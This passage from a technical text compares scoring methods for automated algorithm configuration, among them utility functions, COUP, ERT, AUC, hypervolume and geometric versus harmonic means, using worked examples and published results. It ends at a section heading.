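The three solvers from the previous section show how the choice of constant affects their scores. P solves nine of ten instances in 1 second each, Q solves all ten in 30 seconds each, and R solves eight in 0.1 seconds each. We assume for now that the capped runs would never finish. Under the exponential function with time constant T, P scores 0.9 × e^(−1/T), Q scores e^(−30/T) and R scores 0.8 × e^(−0.1/T).

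| Time constant | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.331 | 0.000 | 0.724 | R |
| 10 s | 0.814 | 0.050 | 0.792 | P |
| 1,000 s | 0.899 | 0.970 | 0.800 | Q |

R scores best when the constant is below about 7.6 seconds, Q when it is above about 275 seconds, and P in between. With the linear function, the best solver changes at about 8.2 and 291 seconds, so switching between these two functions makes almost no difference. With the Pareto function, it changes at 0.9 and 27 seconds, mainly because that function's constant is the shortest possible deadline rather than the average. A designer choosing a function for these solvers should therefore focus mostly on setting the constant and being clear about what it represents.

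The assumption about capped runs is harmless for a constant of 10 seconds, because an answer after the captime of 100 seconds would be worth less than 0.00005. With a constant of 1,000 seconds, the assumption matters, because P would score 0.990 and beat Q if its capped run would have finished just after 100 seconds. A captime is long enough only if the utility of an answer at that point is small.

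One objection is that users can't state their utility so precisely. Graham and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration for Infinite Parameter Spaces*, concede that users don't always find it easy to identify the right function, and leave a tool or guide to help them for future work. The 2025 paper instead tries to determine how much precision the decision needs.

Graham and colleagues rescored the 42 solvers of the 2023 SAT Competition under many versions of PAR-k. With the official captime of 5,000 seconds, the same solver came first for every k. Raising k from 2 without limit changed the average solver's rank by less than one place. Keeping k at 2 and cutting the captime to 1,000 seconds changed it by about four places, and at captimes below roughly 1,000 seconds the official fourth-placed solver came first. A user who expects to have either much more or much less than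 1,000 seconds needs no other information to choose between these two solvers. For a user who doesn't know how much time they will have, the fourth-placed solver is the safer choice because it is never far behind the best.

Some comparisons need no utility function. If one solver has solved at least as large a share of instances as another at every possible time limit, a condition called *first-order stochastic dominance*, it scores at least as high under every utility function. This is because expected utility is a weighted average of the shares solved by each time limit, with most weight on the times at which utility falls fastest. Dominance turned out to be rare. The 2023 winner dominated only two of the other solvers, though it came close with several more. For example, it was ahead of the 21st-placed solver at all time limits above about 10 seconds, and fewer than 10% of successful runs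 by any solver were shorter than that.

This method suits a choice from a fixed list of solvers, each with a full set of recorded runs. A designer must give a configurator its scoring function before it starts, and the runs it makes depend on that function. But the designer can run the search twice, once with the shortest plausible constant and once with the longest. If both searches return settings that do well under either constant, the exact value matters little.

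### Why average utility is easier to measure

Suppose a candidate takes 1 second on nearly every run but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a year. Its mean running time is about 53 minutes. Someone who tests it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no year-long runs and concluding that the mean is 1 second. But those runs lower its average utility by at most 0.0001, so missing them barely changes the estimate of its utility.

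Because utility lies between 0 and 1, there is a simple bound on the number of runs needed. Suppose the designer wants the estimate to be within ε of the true average utility, with a failure probability of at most δ. Half of the permitted error can go to capping. If the evaluator stops runs at the time when utility has fallen to ε/2 and scores them as if they had finished then, it overstates the average by at most ε/2. The other half goes to chance. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded random values is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives the number of runs:

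m = (ln(2/δ) / 2) × ((2 − ε) / ε)²

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 1.844 × 361, or about 666 runs. Under the exponential function with a constant of 10 seconds, utility falls to 0.05 after 10 × ln 20, or about 30 seconds. Testing one candidate therefore takes at most 666 runs of 30 seconds, or about five and a half hours, however long its runs would take without a cap. The captime can't be much shorter, because below 16 seconds, the point where utility is 2ε, some algorithms can't be estimated within 0.1 with any number of runs.

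The same 666 runs would be enough for the St. Petersburg algorithm, even though its mean runtime is infinite. Its average utility here is about 0.65, and a longer captime does not change this value. The rival algorithm, which always takes 12 seconds, scores 0.30.

An error of 0.1 is too large to separate algorithms with similar scores, though. The scores of P and R differ by only 0.022 when the constant is 10 seconds. To be sure of telling them apart, the designer would need an error of about 0.011, which takes nearly 60,000 runs of each. That is the worst case, and a good procedure avoids most of these runs by testing clearly bad candidates only a few times.

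### Procedures that guarantee a low mean

The first configurators with guarantees of this kind aimed at a low mean running time. *Structured Procrastination*, from *Efficiency Through Procrastination* (2017), first runs each instance with a short captime. If the run doesn't finish, the instance goes to the back of a queue with its captime doubled. The procedure therefore spends little time on hard instances until it has done the easier work.

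No number of runs can prove that a candidate's uncapped mean is low, because even if every run so far has been fast, the next could be slow enough to make the mean high. The procedure's guarantee therefore needs an extra parameter, β, for the share of the slowest runs that the user is willing to cut short. *Procrastinating with Confidence* (Kleinberg, Lucier and colleagues, 2019) counts a setting as good enough if its mean, after capping at most a share β of its runs, is within a factor 1 + ε of the best setting's mean.

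Ruling out one bad setting can take time proportional to the best mean divided by ε²β. β appears in the formula because it takes about 1/β runs to get one from the slowest fraction β. Lowering β from 5% to 0.1% makes the worst case take fifty times as long. A utility score doesn't need β because the utility function already limits how much the slowest runs can matter.

Structured Procrastination was also slow on easy problems because it measured every setting precisely, including hopeless ones. Its successors were designed to avoid this. *LeapsAndBounds* (2018) has a better worst-case bound and returns an answer significantly faster. It starts with a guess at an upper limit for the best mean and doubles the guess whenever a phase fails. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (2022) describes the next version, CapsAndRuns, which first estimates a captime for each setting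 and then races the settings against each other. Both methods need ε and β in advance, and the user can't predict how long they will take. The procedure by Kleinberg and colleagues instead always runs the setting whose mean could still be the lowest, given the runs so far. The user can stop it at any time, and its guarantee improves the longer it runs.

### How COUP works

In 2023, Graham and colleagues applied the same ideas to utility, but their procedure could handle only a small, fixed list of candidates and kept running each one until it could prove another was better. Graham and Leyton-Brown removed both limits in 2024 with COUP (Continuous, Optimistic Utilitarian Procrastination). The version for a fixed list is called OUP.

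For every candidate, COUP keeps a captime, which starts at 1 second, and an upper and a lower bound on the candidate's true average utility, which start at 1 and 0. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick the candidate with the highest upper bound and run it on one more instance.
2. If capping now causes more uncertainty about this candidate than the small number of runs does, double its captime and repeat its capped runs.
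3. Recalculate its two bounds.
4. Once the highest upper bound is close enough to the highest lower bound, sample some new candidates and add them to the list.

When the user stops the search, COUP returns the candidate with the highest lower bound. The bounds are

upper = average utility so far + (1 − u(captime)) × a

lower = average utility so far − a − u(captime) × share of runs capped

where a is the allowance for chance, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs. The average counts capped runs as if they had finished at the captime, which can only flatter the candidate. The upper bound therefore needs no correction for capping, while the lower bound subtracts the most that capping could have added.

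Suppose COUP compares P, Q and R under the exponential function with a constant of 10 seconds and a failure probability of 0.05. Q needs 30 seconds per instance, so all its early runs are capped, and COUP doubles the captime to 2 seconds and then 4. An answer after 4 seconds would have a utility of 0.67. After about fifty runs, the allowance for chance is about 0.41, and Q's upper bound is 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.41, or about 0.80. P's upper bound is almost certainly higher than its true utility of 0.814, so COUP stops running Q before any of Q's runs has finished. This is right for a user who needs answers within seconds. With a constant of 1,000 seconds, the early capped runs would hardly lower Q's upper bound, and COUP would keep raising the captime until Q began to finish.

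Nobody can test every setting when some parameters are continuous, so the guarantee leaves the top share γ of all settings out of the comparison. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned setting's expected utility is at most ε below that of the best remaining setting. Both ε and γ shrink as the search continues. By the formula in the 2025 paper, 1,000 randomly chosen settings and a δ of 0.01 give a γ of about 2%.

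The guarantee therefore doesn't cover anything rarer than that. If one setting in a million is outstanding, COUP can miss it and still meet the guarantee. "All settings" also means settings weighted by how often the sampling method proposes them. Leyton-Brown suggests that language models might be a useful source of new candidates. γ would then be a share of the programs the model tends to write, and the formula would hold only if COUP drew them independently from a fixed distribution. A system like AlphaEvolve doesn't meet that condition, because it bases each program on earlier ones.

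### COUP against SMAC and Hyperband

Graham and Leyton-Brown first tested their procedures on existing running times for the SAT solver minisat and on predicted ones for CPLEX. OUP often needed a tenth of the time its 2023 predecessor took to prove the same ε. They also compared COUP with Hyperband, a popular method that gives many settings a small budget and repeatedly gives the better ones more. On a set of wildlife conservation problems, Hyperband found a good setting sooner but stopped improving before it reached the best one, while COUP kept improving. Hyperband's results also depended heavily on budget parameters that the user must set in advance.

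The 2025 version has four improvements. It uses tighter bounds, which help most when utilities are close to 0 or 1. In each round it runs two candidates, the one with the best average so far and the strongest remaining challenger. It determines automatically when to add a candidate by comparing how much it could still gain from the existing candidates with how much it might gain from untried settings. It also chooses every second new setting with a statistical model trained on the runs so far, much as SMAC does, and picks the rest at random to preserve the guarantee.

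Graham and colleagues compared this version of COUP with SMAC on 80 pairs of SAT solver and instance set (four solvers and 20 sets), with four days of search for each. In 71 pairs, the two final settings had utilities within 10% of each other. Of the other nine, SMAC did better in five and COUP in four.

This is good evidence that the guarantee requires little sacrifice in practice, but weaker evidence that the settings were equally fast. The utility function fell with the logarithm of time, from 1 at a thousandth of a second to 0 at an hour, so each doubling of the running time lowered utility by only about 0.046. If one setting typically takes 1 second and another 2.3 seconds, their utilities are within 10% of each other. The guarantees were also uneven, since every solver had at least one set of instances on which COUP could not prove a small ε in the time available.

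In 2026, Leyton-Brown presented a larger comparison from a working paper with Graham, using four solvers, 20 sets of instances, three utility functions and ten repetitions. All the procedures eventually found good settings. COUP usually did better than SMAC throughout the search, and it matched or beat Hyperband. The presentation gives these results as curves and a verbal summary, without a count of wins or an average margin, so the 2025 figures are still more useful for judging the size of any difference.

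SMAC can optimise any score, including average utility. A designer who already uses it can therefore switch to a utility function without changing configurators, and would give up only the guarantee.

The 2026 experiments also ran into a practical problem, because many combinations of solver, instances and utility function were trivial. If every setting finishes within seconds and the function stays at 1 for 24 hours, they all score 1. If every setting takes hours and the function reaches 0 after a second, they all score 0. Leyton-Brown attributes this to the constants, not to the choice of function. To get informative comparisons, the researchers set the constants from preliminary runs. For the linear function, for example, they chose the constant that gave the best preliminary setting an average utility of 0.5.

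That makes sense for comparing configurators, but a user who did the same would be changing the goal to suit the candidates. If all settings score 1 under a function that describes the user's needs, tuning can't improve anything. If they all score 0, none is useful yet, and the scores don't show which are closest to being useful. A designer can then search with a longer time constant until some settings begin to score under the original function, and use the original function to make the final choice.

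## Scores based on solution quality: one deadline, one target or the whole run

A SAT solver has a clear finishing time because it stops once it has an answer, but many optimisation programs don't. The delivery company's routing program, for example, finds some routes within a second and then looks for shorter ones until someone stops it, usually without proving that its routes are the shortest possible. For such programs, the evaluator can record a *progress curve*, the quality of the best solution so far at each moment of the run. There are three main ways to turn that curve into a score.

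### Fixed-budget, fixed-target and anytime scores

A *fixed-budget* score is the quality of the best solution found by a chosen time, normally the captime. It suits a user with a known deadline, and the designer can use it without knowing how good the best possible solution is.

A *fixed-target* score is the time a candidate takes to reach a chosen quality, such as routes within 1% of the best known. This turns quality back into running time, so PAR-k or a utility function would work here too. Researchers who study optimisation heuristics often use the *expected running time* (ERT) instead:

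ERT = total evaluations spent over all runs / number of runs that reached the target

An evaluation here is one check of a solution's quality. Counting evaluations instead of seconds makes the result independent of the hardware. Each run stops when it reaches the target or the captime.

Suppose a candidate makes ten runs with a captime of 1,000 evaluations. Eight runs reach the target after 200 evaluations each, and two fail. The ERT is (8 × 200 + 2 × 1,000) / 8 = 450, which equals the capped mean of 360 divided by the success rate of 0.8. ERT estimates the average number of evaluations a user needs to reach the target when restarting after each failed run. It therefore needs no penalty constant like the k in PAR-k, but it is infinite if no run succeeds.

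An *anytime* score uses the whole curve. The most common one today is the *area under the curve* (AUC), which Ye, Doerr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Configuration of Genetic Algorithms by Tuning for Anytime Performance*, define roughly as follows. The designer chooses m quality targets, from easy to hard, and z points in time. With r runs,

AUC = (number of combinations of run, target and time in which the run has reached the target by that time) / (r × m × z)

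A candidate that reaches every target at once scores 1, and one that never reaches any scores 0.

The other anytime score, *hypervolume*, comes from research on problems with two conflicting goals. Radulescu, López-Ibáñez and Stützle (2013) explain the idea: an algorithm should minimise both time and solution cost, and hypervolume turns the trade-off between the two into a single number that an ordinary configurator can optimise. The designer sets a reference point, made up of the latest time T and the worst cost c that still count. The score is the area between the progress curve and that point:

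hypervolume = ∫ max(0, c − best cost found by time t) dt, for t from 0 to T

If the AUC uses many targets, evenly spaced between c and the best possible cost, and times evenly spaced up to T, it is the average hypervolume divided by the largest possible hypervolume.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose the company tests two routing programs, F and S, for 100 seconds each. F improves its routes quickly at first and then stops improving, while S starts slowly but ends up with better routes.

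| Routes within this distance of the best known | F | S |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | after 1 s | after 10 s |
| 5% | after 2 s | after 20 s |
| 3% | after 10 s | after 30 s |
| 1% | never | after 40 s |

For simplicity, neither program improves between these times. The scores are then:

| Score | F | S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the best known routes after 15 s | 3% | 10% | F |
| Gap after 100 s | 3% | 1% | S |
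| Time to come within 3% | 10 s | 30 s | F |
| Time to come within 1% | never | 40 s | S |
| AUC with the four targets, every second up to 100 s counting equally | 0.72 | 0.75 | S |
| AUC with the four targets, every doubling of time from 1 s to 100 s counting equally | 0.59 | 0.33 | F |
| Hypervolume, reference point 100 s and 15% | 1,165 | 1,110 | F |
| Hypervolume, reference point 100 s and 5% | 180 | 260 | S |

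The last four rows show that anytime scores still depend on choices like a deadline or a target, despite their reputation for avoiding them. On the ordinary time scale, S has the better AUC only if the captime is above 87 seconds. If the designer drops the 1% target, F wins. Hypervolume counts percentage points, so a reference cost of 15% gives F a lot of credit for having decent routes while S has none. A reference cost of 5% removes most of that credit.

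We can settle these details with the utility functions of the previous section. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the 100 seconds, and each percentage point costs the company the same, then the expected gap at the deadline is 3.35% for F and 3.9% for S, counting "no routes yet" as a gap of 15%. These figures are the hypervolumes in the seventh row, divided by 100 and subtracted from 15. Hypervolume is therefore a fixed-budget score averaged over possible deadlines. Counting every doubling of time equally means assuming that the deadline is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 seconds as between 50 and 100. A designer who knows roughly when users stop their runs can choose the time scale accordingly.

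### Tuning for the whole run

López-Ibáñez and Stützle (2014), in *Automatically Improving the Anytime Behaviour of Optimisation Algorithms*, used hypervolume to tune two different programs. One was SCIP, an open-source solver for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has more than 200 parameters. On a scale where 1 is perfect, tuning raised SCIP's average hypervolume on the test instances from 0.985 with the default settings to 0.994, which reduced the shortfall from 1 by 60%. The difference between the two scores looks small because most of the 300-second run comes after the solver has found good solutions.

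They also tuned SCIP with a weighted hypervolume, which lets the designer give some parts of the curve more weight, and compared the three settings on three simpler criteria.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at which the run found its best solution | default | weighted hypervolume | plain hypervolume |
| Quality after 10 seconds | weighted hypervolume | plain hypervolume | default |
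| Quality after 300 seconds (differences not significant) | weighted hypervolume | default | plain hypervolume |

The setting with the best hypervolume won none of these comparisons. Its bad result on the first criterion matters little, since a solver that gets stuck early also finds its best solution early. The second row matters more, and there both tuned settings beat the default after 10 seconds. The third row gives no clear evidence that this early advantage came with worse final solutions.

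The second program was MAX-MIN Ant System, which solves the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. Simulated ants build tours, and later ants prefer links from good earlier tours. López-Ibáñez and Stützle looked for rules that change a parameter, such as the number of ants, during the run. For each of four parameters, they compared a hand-designed rule with rules found by irace and ParamILS using 1,000 runs each. The default had a hypervolume of 0.908. The hand-designed rules reached between 0.915 and 0.950, and both configurators found better rules for all four parameters.

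They also varied the reference point. As expected, a reference point that gave more weight to speed produced a setting that improved faster but ended with slightly worse tours. The opposite change had no clear effect. All the tuned settings scored between 0.958 and 0.963, far better than the default, so the choice of reference point mattered much less here than it did for F and S. The choice of configurator sometimes mattered more. In one comparison on SCIP, irace raised the hypervolume from 0.986 to 0.993, while ParamILS reached only 0.987.

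Other researchers have had similar success with anytime scores. López-Ibáñez, Liao and Stützle (2012) used hypervolume to improve on the default settings of IPOP-CMA-ES, an optimiser for continuous variables. Aziz-Alaoui, Doerr and Dreo (2021), in *Towards Large Scale Automated Algorithm Design by Integrating Modular Benchmarking Frameworks*, used irace to choose among 1,630,475 versions of a genetic algorithm, a method that keeps a population of solutions and improves it by random changes and recombination. Their score was close to the AUC. On each of 19 artificial problems, the best of 15 irace results beat the best hand-picked version, by 1% to 30% (median 13%). These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tuned and compared the algorithms on the same problem instances.

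A single setting is still a compromise if users have very different amounts of time. With a known deadline, the delivery company should run F when it has less than 30 seconds and S when it has more than 40. *A method for the automated configuration of anytime portfolios of algorithms* (Schede and Tierney, 2026) presents a configurator that returns a portfolio of settings for different running times. To save computing time, the configurator uses a learned model to stop unpromising settings early. It then solves integer programs to decide which settings to discard and which running times to assign to the rest. Such a portfolio helps only users who know at the start of a run how long they have. Someone who may be interrupted at any moment still has to start with one setting, and an anytime score is the natural way to choose it.

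### Why the goal can be a poor guide for the search

Hall, Oliveto and Sudholt (2022) proved in *On the Impact of the Performance Metric on Efficient Algorithm Configuration* that scoring candidates by their time to the optimum can fail completely to identify the one that reaches it fastest. They also proved that a different score can find that candidate with much shorter runs.

Hall and colleagues' first result concerns captimes so short that no candidate reaches the optimum on any training instance. PAR-k then counts every run as k times the captime, so all candidates get the same score. The configurator can only choose at random, and Hall and colleagues call it *blind*. More runs, a different k or another way of averaging would not help.

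This happens even at surprisingly long captimes. Hall and colleagues consider problems whose solutions are strings of n bits, and algorithms that create each new solution by changing one existing solution, treating all positions and both bit values alike. An earlier theorem shows that, for large n, such an algorithm almost certainly needs at least (n ln n)/2 evaluations to reach an optimum on any problem with no more than about e^(√n / log² n) optima. A configurator that scores by time to the optimum therefore cannot tell such algorithms apart on these problems if the captime is at most (n ln n)/2, which is 3,454 evaluations for n = 1,000.

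The proof applies to any captime that stays fixed at this level. Structured Procrastination, from the previous section, avoids the problem by doubling the captime of runs that don't finish.

Hall and colleagues then studied a configurator that scores candidates by the best quality at the captime. They used OneMax, a very simple test problem in which the quality of a bit string is the number of bits that match a hidden target string. The algorithm starts with a random string, flips k randomly chosen bits at each step, and keeps the result unless it is worse. The configurator has to choose k from 1 to 5. The right choice is 1, because it reaches the optimum fastest.

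With the quality score, the configurator almost certainly returns k = 1 for any captime of at least 0.975n. For n = 1,000, that is 975 evaluations, less than a third of a length at which a time-based configurator still cannot tell the candidates apart. After 975 evaluations, about 19% of the bits are still wrong even for k = 1, so no candidate is near the optimum, but the quality score works because the best candidate is already ahead. The advantage grows with n, since n ln n grows faster than n.

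### When the quality score misleads

The quality score can also fail, because the setting that is best at the captime may be slower to reach the optimum. Hall and colleagues report that the configurator returns such a setting, k = 5, for captimes from 0.02n to 0.72n.

This happens because each version's rate of improvement depends on x, the share of bits that are still wrong. For large n, the expected improvement per step is x for k = 1, 3x² for k = 3 and 10x³(1 − x/2) for k = 5. At the start, when half the bits are wrong, these values are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.94 bits, so flipping five bits gives nearly twice the improvement of flipping one. When only a tenth are wrong, they are 0.1, 0.03 and 0.0095, because flipping five random bits now mostly breaks correct ones.

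The upper end of the published range is wrong, however. To decide which version is ahead, the paper's calculation uses 10x³ as the improvement for k = 5, leaving out the factor (1 − x/2) in its own formula. This overstates the early progress of k = 5 by up to a third. Using the full formula gives the following shares of wrong bits:

| Captime | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
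| 0.1n | 45.2% | 43.5% | 42.5% | k = 5 |
| 0.4n | 33.5% | 31.3% | 30.9% | k = 5 |
| 0.6n | 27.4% | 26.3% | 26.8% | k = 3 |
| 0.72n | 24.3% | 24.0% | 25.0% | k = 3 |
| 0.975n | 18.9% | 20.3% | 22.1% | k = 1 |

On this calculation, k = 5 is best up to about 0.48n, k = 3 from there to about 0.76n, and k = 1 after that. The paper's conclusion that k = 3 is never best also results from the missing factor. But the correction doesn't change the main findings that k = 1 is best from 0.975n onwards and that a quality score with too short a captime selects the wrong candidate.

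This failure is harder to notice than the one where every run is capped, because there the designer can see that all the scores are the same. With a captime of 0.4n, the quality score separates the candidates clearly and consistently, and more runs only make the wrong choice look more certain. The obvious check is to run a few leading candidates for several times as long and see whether their order changes.

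On some problems the same candidate leads throughout the run, so the deadline doesn't change which one is ahead. Hall and colleagues' second test problem, Ridge, has a single path of n steps to the optimum, and k = 1 is always the most likely to take the next step. A time-based configurator cannot tell the candidates apart on Ridge up to a captime of almost n², or about a million evaluations for n = 1,000. The quality score works even if each run lasts only one evaluation, as long as every comparison uses n^1.5 runs, or about 32,000 for the same n.

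These proofs concern artificial problems and an algorithm with one parameter, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to a routing program. The mechanism should carry over, because it only requires that most runs miss the target. Hall and colleagues also point out that the same problem arises with targets easier than the optimum, whenever the captime is too short for the best candidate to reach them. Scoring by time to the optimum also requires knowing how good the optimum is, and users of real optimisation programs often don't know this.

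### Tuning for AUC when the goal is ERT

AUC should partly avoid both failures. Its easy targets distinguish between candidates that never reach the final target, and its hard targets give some credit for getting further. Ye and colleagues tested whether AUC is therefore a better guide than ERT when the goal is a low ERT.

They used 25 problems with 100-bit solutions, including OneMax, and a genetic algorithm with four parameters: the number of parents, the number of offspring, the mutation rate and the probability of recombining two parents. Three configurators searched for good settings: irace; MIP-EGO, which fits a statistical model much as SMAC does; and MIES, which is an evolutionary algorithm. Each configurator could test settings 5,000 times per problem, and each test was ten runs of up to 50,000 evaluations. The researchers did this once with ERT as the score and once with AUC, then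 ran every returned setting another 100 times and compared the ERTs.

Tuning for AUC gave a better ERT than tuning for ERT on 13 of the 25 problems with irace, 12 with MIP-EGO and 9 with MIES. That is 34 of 75 comparisons, so by this count AUC was not the better score to tune for overall. But it gave the better result much more often than one would expect, given that the alternative was tuning for the actual goal.

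F19 is a physics problem that asks for an arrangement of magnetic spins in which neighbours agree. A very simple algorithm with one parent and one offspring needs 9,467 evaluations on average to reach the target. irace could have chosen this algorithm, but when it tuned for ERT, it returned a setting with 98 parents and 94 offspring that never reached the target in 100 runs. When it tuned for AUC, it returned a setting with a single parent that reached the target in every run. On three other problems, the ERT-tuned setting also never reached the target, while the AUC-tuned one did in some runs.

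Ye and colleagues attribute this to candidates that fail in all ten runs and therefore have an infinite ERT. Such candidates are common early in a search, and ERT can't be used to tell which of them came closest to the target. ERT is also very unreliable for a candidate that succeeds in only one or two of the ten runs. With AUC, irace can learn from the failures and stop testing candidates in the worst regions of the search space.

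Tuning for AUC did not help irace on some problems. On F15, tuning for ERT was significantly better. On F2, F3, F5 and F20, most runs took about the same time under both settings, but the times varied more under the AUC-tuned setting. On F21 and F24, the AUC-tuned setting did well on the easier targets but failed to reach the final one more often than the ERT-tuned setting. This is clearest on F21, where the AUC-tuned setting was ahead for most of the run, up to a quality of 258, but then fell behind on the way to the target of 260.

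The F21 result follows from how AUC works. Ye and colleagues used 100 evenly spaced targets, so a candidate that never reaches the last one loses only a hundredth of the maximum score. A slightly faster start can make up for that. One remedy is to search with AUC, keep several of the best candidates, and then choose among them by ERT with plenty of runs. Another is to place more targets near the end. Ye and colleagues themselves suggest optimising both scores together.

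Chance also affects these comparisons. A separate experiment on eight of the problems varied how many tests irace could make. Tuning for AUC gave the best ERT on five of the eight, including F20 and F21, where it had not done so before. Giving irace more tests did not reliably improve the result when it tuned for ERT.

The most practical finding is that tuning for AUC works at captimes too short for tuning for ERT. Ye and colleagues tried 16 captimes on OneMax and the related problem LeadingOnes, from half to twice the simple algorithm's ERT, with 20 irace runs for each. On OneMax, tuning for ERT found nothing useful when the captime was below 665 evaluations, the point at which the simple algorithm typically finishes. Tuning for AUC worked even there, and still gave better ERTs when the captime was longer. On LeadingOnes, AUC again worked at every captime, while ERT failed at the short ones.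 This is close to what Hall and colleagues' theorem predicts. Designers usually don't know at the start of a search how long a good candidate will need, so AUC is the less risky choice.

### Partial credit in searches with language models

The same issue arises when a score counts complete successes instead of measuring time. In one of the mathematical problems that Georgiev and colleagues gave to AlphaEvolve, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that as many as possible touch. The natural score is the number of touching cylinders, but moving two cylinders from far apart to almost touching doesn't change that number, so the search can't detect most improvements. The researchers instead used a continuous score based on the distances between the cylinders, and found that the search was faster and more successful.

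They report that continuous scores were more effective "in some cases" but give no controlled comparison, so this is weaker evidence than Ye and colleagues' experiments. It still fits the same explanation, as does the stalled search for hyperplanes in the first section. Partial credit can mislead the search, because an arrangement in which all the cylinders almost touch may be impossible to complete, just as k = 5 leads early on OneMax and then falls behind. Even when the distance score guides the search, the exact count is needed to confirm that a result solves the problem.

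The use of AUC has also spread from parameter tuning to systems where a language model writes the whole optimiser. Huang and colleagues score each generated program by its AUC on two standard collections, one of 23 bit-string problems and one of 24 continuous problems. Partial credit is probably even more useful here than in parameter tuning, because a newly written program may be far from reaching any demanding target.

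Their simple search method keeps one program, has the language model write a new version, and retains the better of the two. The prompts include the code of established optimisers as examples. Compared with six other language-model methods, this one had the best average rank in five of six combinations of model and problem collection. Only one program is kept each time, so AUC determines every step of the search. But AUC was also the measure of success, so the ranking doesn't show which method would be best for a user who needs to reach one particular target, and F21 shows that it could be a different one.

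## Combining results across instances and goals

A search compares candidates on dozens of instances, and often on memory use or simplicity as well as speed and solution quality. Any sensible rule would select a candidate that was better in every respect, but there usually isn't one. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Algorithm Selection*, point out that tuning for a diverse set of instances often means giving up performance on some to improve it on others. The rule for combining results determines how much improvement on some instances is enough to make up for a loss on others.

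### Sums, ratios and geometric means

The simplest rule adds up the running times, which ranks candidates in the same order as the mean. It counts every second equally, so it suits a user who solves the instances one after another. Long instances therefore dominate the result. Cutting 1% from the running time of a 1,000-second instance reduces the total as much as eliminating a 10-second instance.

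To stop long instances from dominating, designers often divide each running time by a baseline program's time and average the ratios. The comparison then depends on the baseline. Suppose X takes 1 second on one instance and 100 on another, while Y takes 10 seconds on each. With Y as the baseline, X's ratios are 0.1 and 10, which average 5.05, so X looks about five times slower. With X as the baseline, Y's ratios are 10 and 0.1, so Y looks about five times slower. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a modified system looks 2.6 times faster on average, although the two systems are equal by the geometric mean of the same measurements. Philip Fleming and John Wallace had explained the mistake in 1986.

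The geometric mean avoids the problem because the geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so the baseline cancels out. *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) recommends it for this reason. X and Y both have a geometric mean of 10 seconds and tie. Yet X needs 101 seconds in total and Y only 20, and many users would not call that a tie. The *shifted geometric mean* is a compromise that adds a constant s to every time first and subtracts it at the end:

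shifted geometric mean = ((t₁ + s) × … × (tₙ + s))^(1/n) − s

| Rule | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time (s) | 101 | 20 | Y |
| Mean ratio to Y's times | 5.05 | 1 | Y |
| Mean ratio to X's times | 1 | 5.05 | X |
| Geometric mean (s) | 10 | 10 | tie |
| Geometric mean shifted by 10 s | 24.8 | 10 | Y |
| Slowest instance (s) | 100 | 10 | Y |

Y wins here with any shift above zero. The larger the shift, the closer the ranking comes to that of the ordinary mean. The shift mainly makes differences of a fraction of a second nearly irrelevant. With a shift of 10 seconds, halving a time of 0.1 seconds counts less than a hundredth as much as halving one of 100 seconds, while without the shift the two would count equally. This changes the winner among the solvers P, Q and R from the section on running time. R won under the plain geometric mean, but with the shift P scores 3.8 and R 6.3,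 where lower is better.

Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, reduces the choice to whether absolute or relative changes matter to the user. If the instances are parts of one job, a second saved on any of them is worth the same, so total time is the right score. In a benchmark collection, the running times are often accidental. On one machine, a program from the SPEC collection for testing processors takes 503 seconds and another takes 113, but that doesn't make the slower one 4.5 times as important. Equal percentage improvements should then count equally, which means using the geometric mean. The running times of training instances for an automated search are often accidental too, since designers tend to pick sizes that keep the search's computing time manageable.

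### When one huge speedup hides a slowdown

The geometric mean can overrate a candidate that becomes extremely fast on a few instances. In *GSO*, a benchmark in which language-model agents speed up existing software, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) give the example of speedups of 0.1 and 1,000 on two tests. The geometric mean is 10, although one test now takes ten times as long. They report that agents do make such changes, so they use the harmonic mean, which is 0.2 here.

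The harmonic mean of the speedups is 1 divided by the mean ratio of new to old running times. Even an infinite speedup on one instance only lowers that instance's ratio to zero, so it can't offset much slowdown on the others. Like any mean ratio, this score depends on the baseline, but here the baseline is the original program, which is a natural choice and stays the same throughout the search.

The harmonic mean still allows some slowdowns. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerate Bench* that speedups of 0.75 and 1,000 have a harmonic mean of about 1.5. If no instance may get slower, the evaluator has to check for slowdowns separately, with some tolerance for timing noise. This rarely mattered in their data. Of 175 programs that were at least 1.25 times faster overall, eight were slower on at least one case, and only one of those was slower in all its repeated timings.

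In a benchmark where coding agents try to speed up 32 scientific programs, the choice of mean changed which agent won. The main score is the average share of running time saved, with incorrect programs scored as zero. It ranks agents in the same order as the harmonic mean of their speedups.

| Agent | Running time saved | Geometric mean speedup | Tasks at least 1.25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
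| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83 | 32 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94 | 27 of 32 |

A program that runs twice as fast saves 50% and one that runs eight times as fast saves 87.5%, so there is little left to gain from further speedups. The geometric mean gives the same credit for every doubling. It therefore favours Opus, which failed more often but was faster when it succeeded. (Three of its failures were runs that the provider's safety system stopped.)

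As with the SAT solvers of 2007, most rules produce the same leader. When Liu and colleagues rescored an earlier round of twelve agents under seven rules, the same agent came first under six. The exception was the logarithm of the speedup with no upper limit, which is equivalent to the geometric mean. Under that rule, two of the 32 tasks contributed 38% of the total score, up from 22%.

They also show how much a poor baseline can affect a ranking. When they scored each agent relative to the best speedup any agent achieved on each task, and took the harmonic mean, Kimi K3 dropped from eleventh place to last. It had failed on one task where the best agent achieved an 89-fold speedup over the original, and that failure accounts for more than half of the sum that determines its score.

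### Average rank

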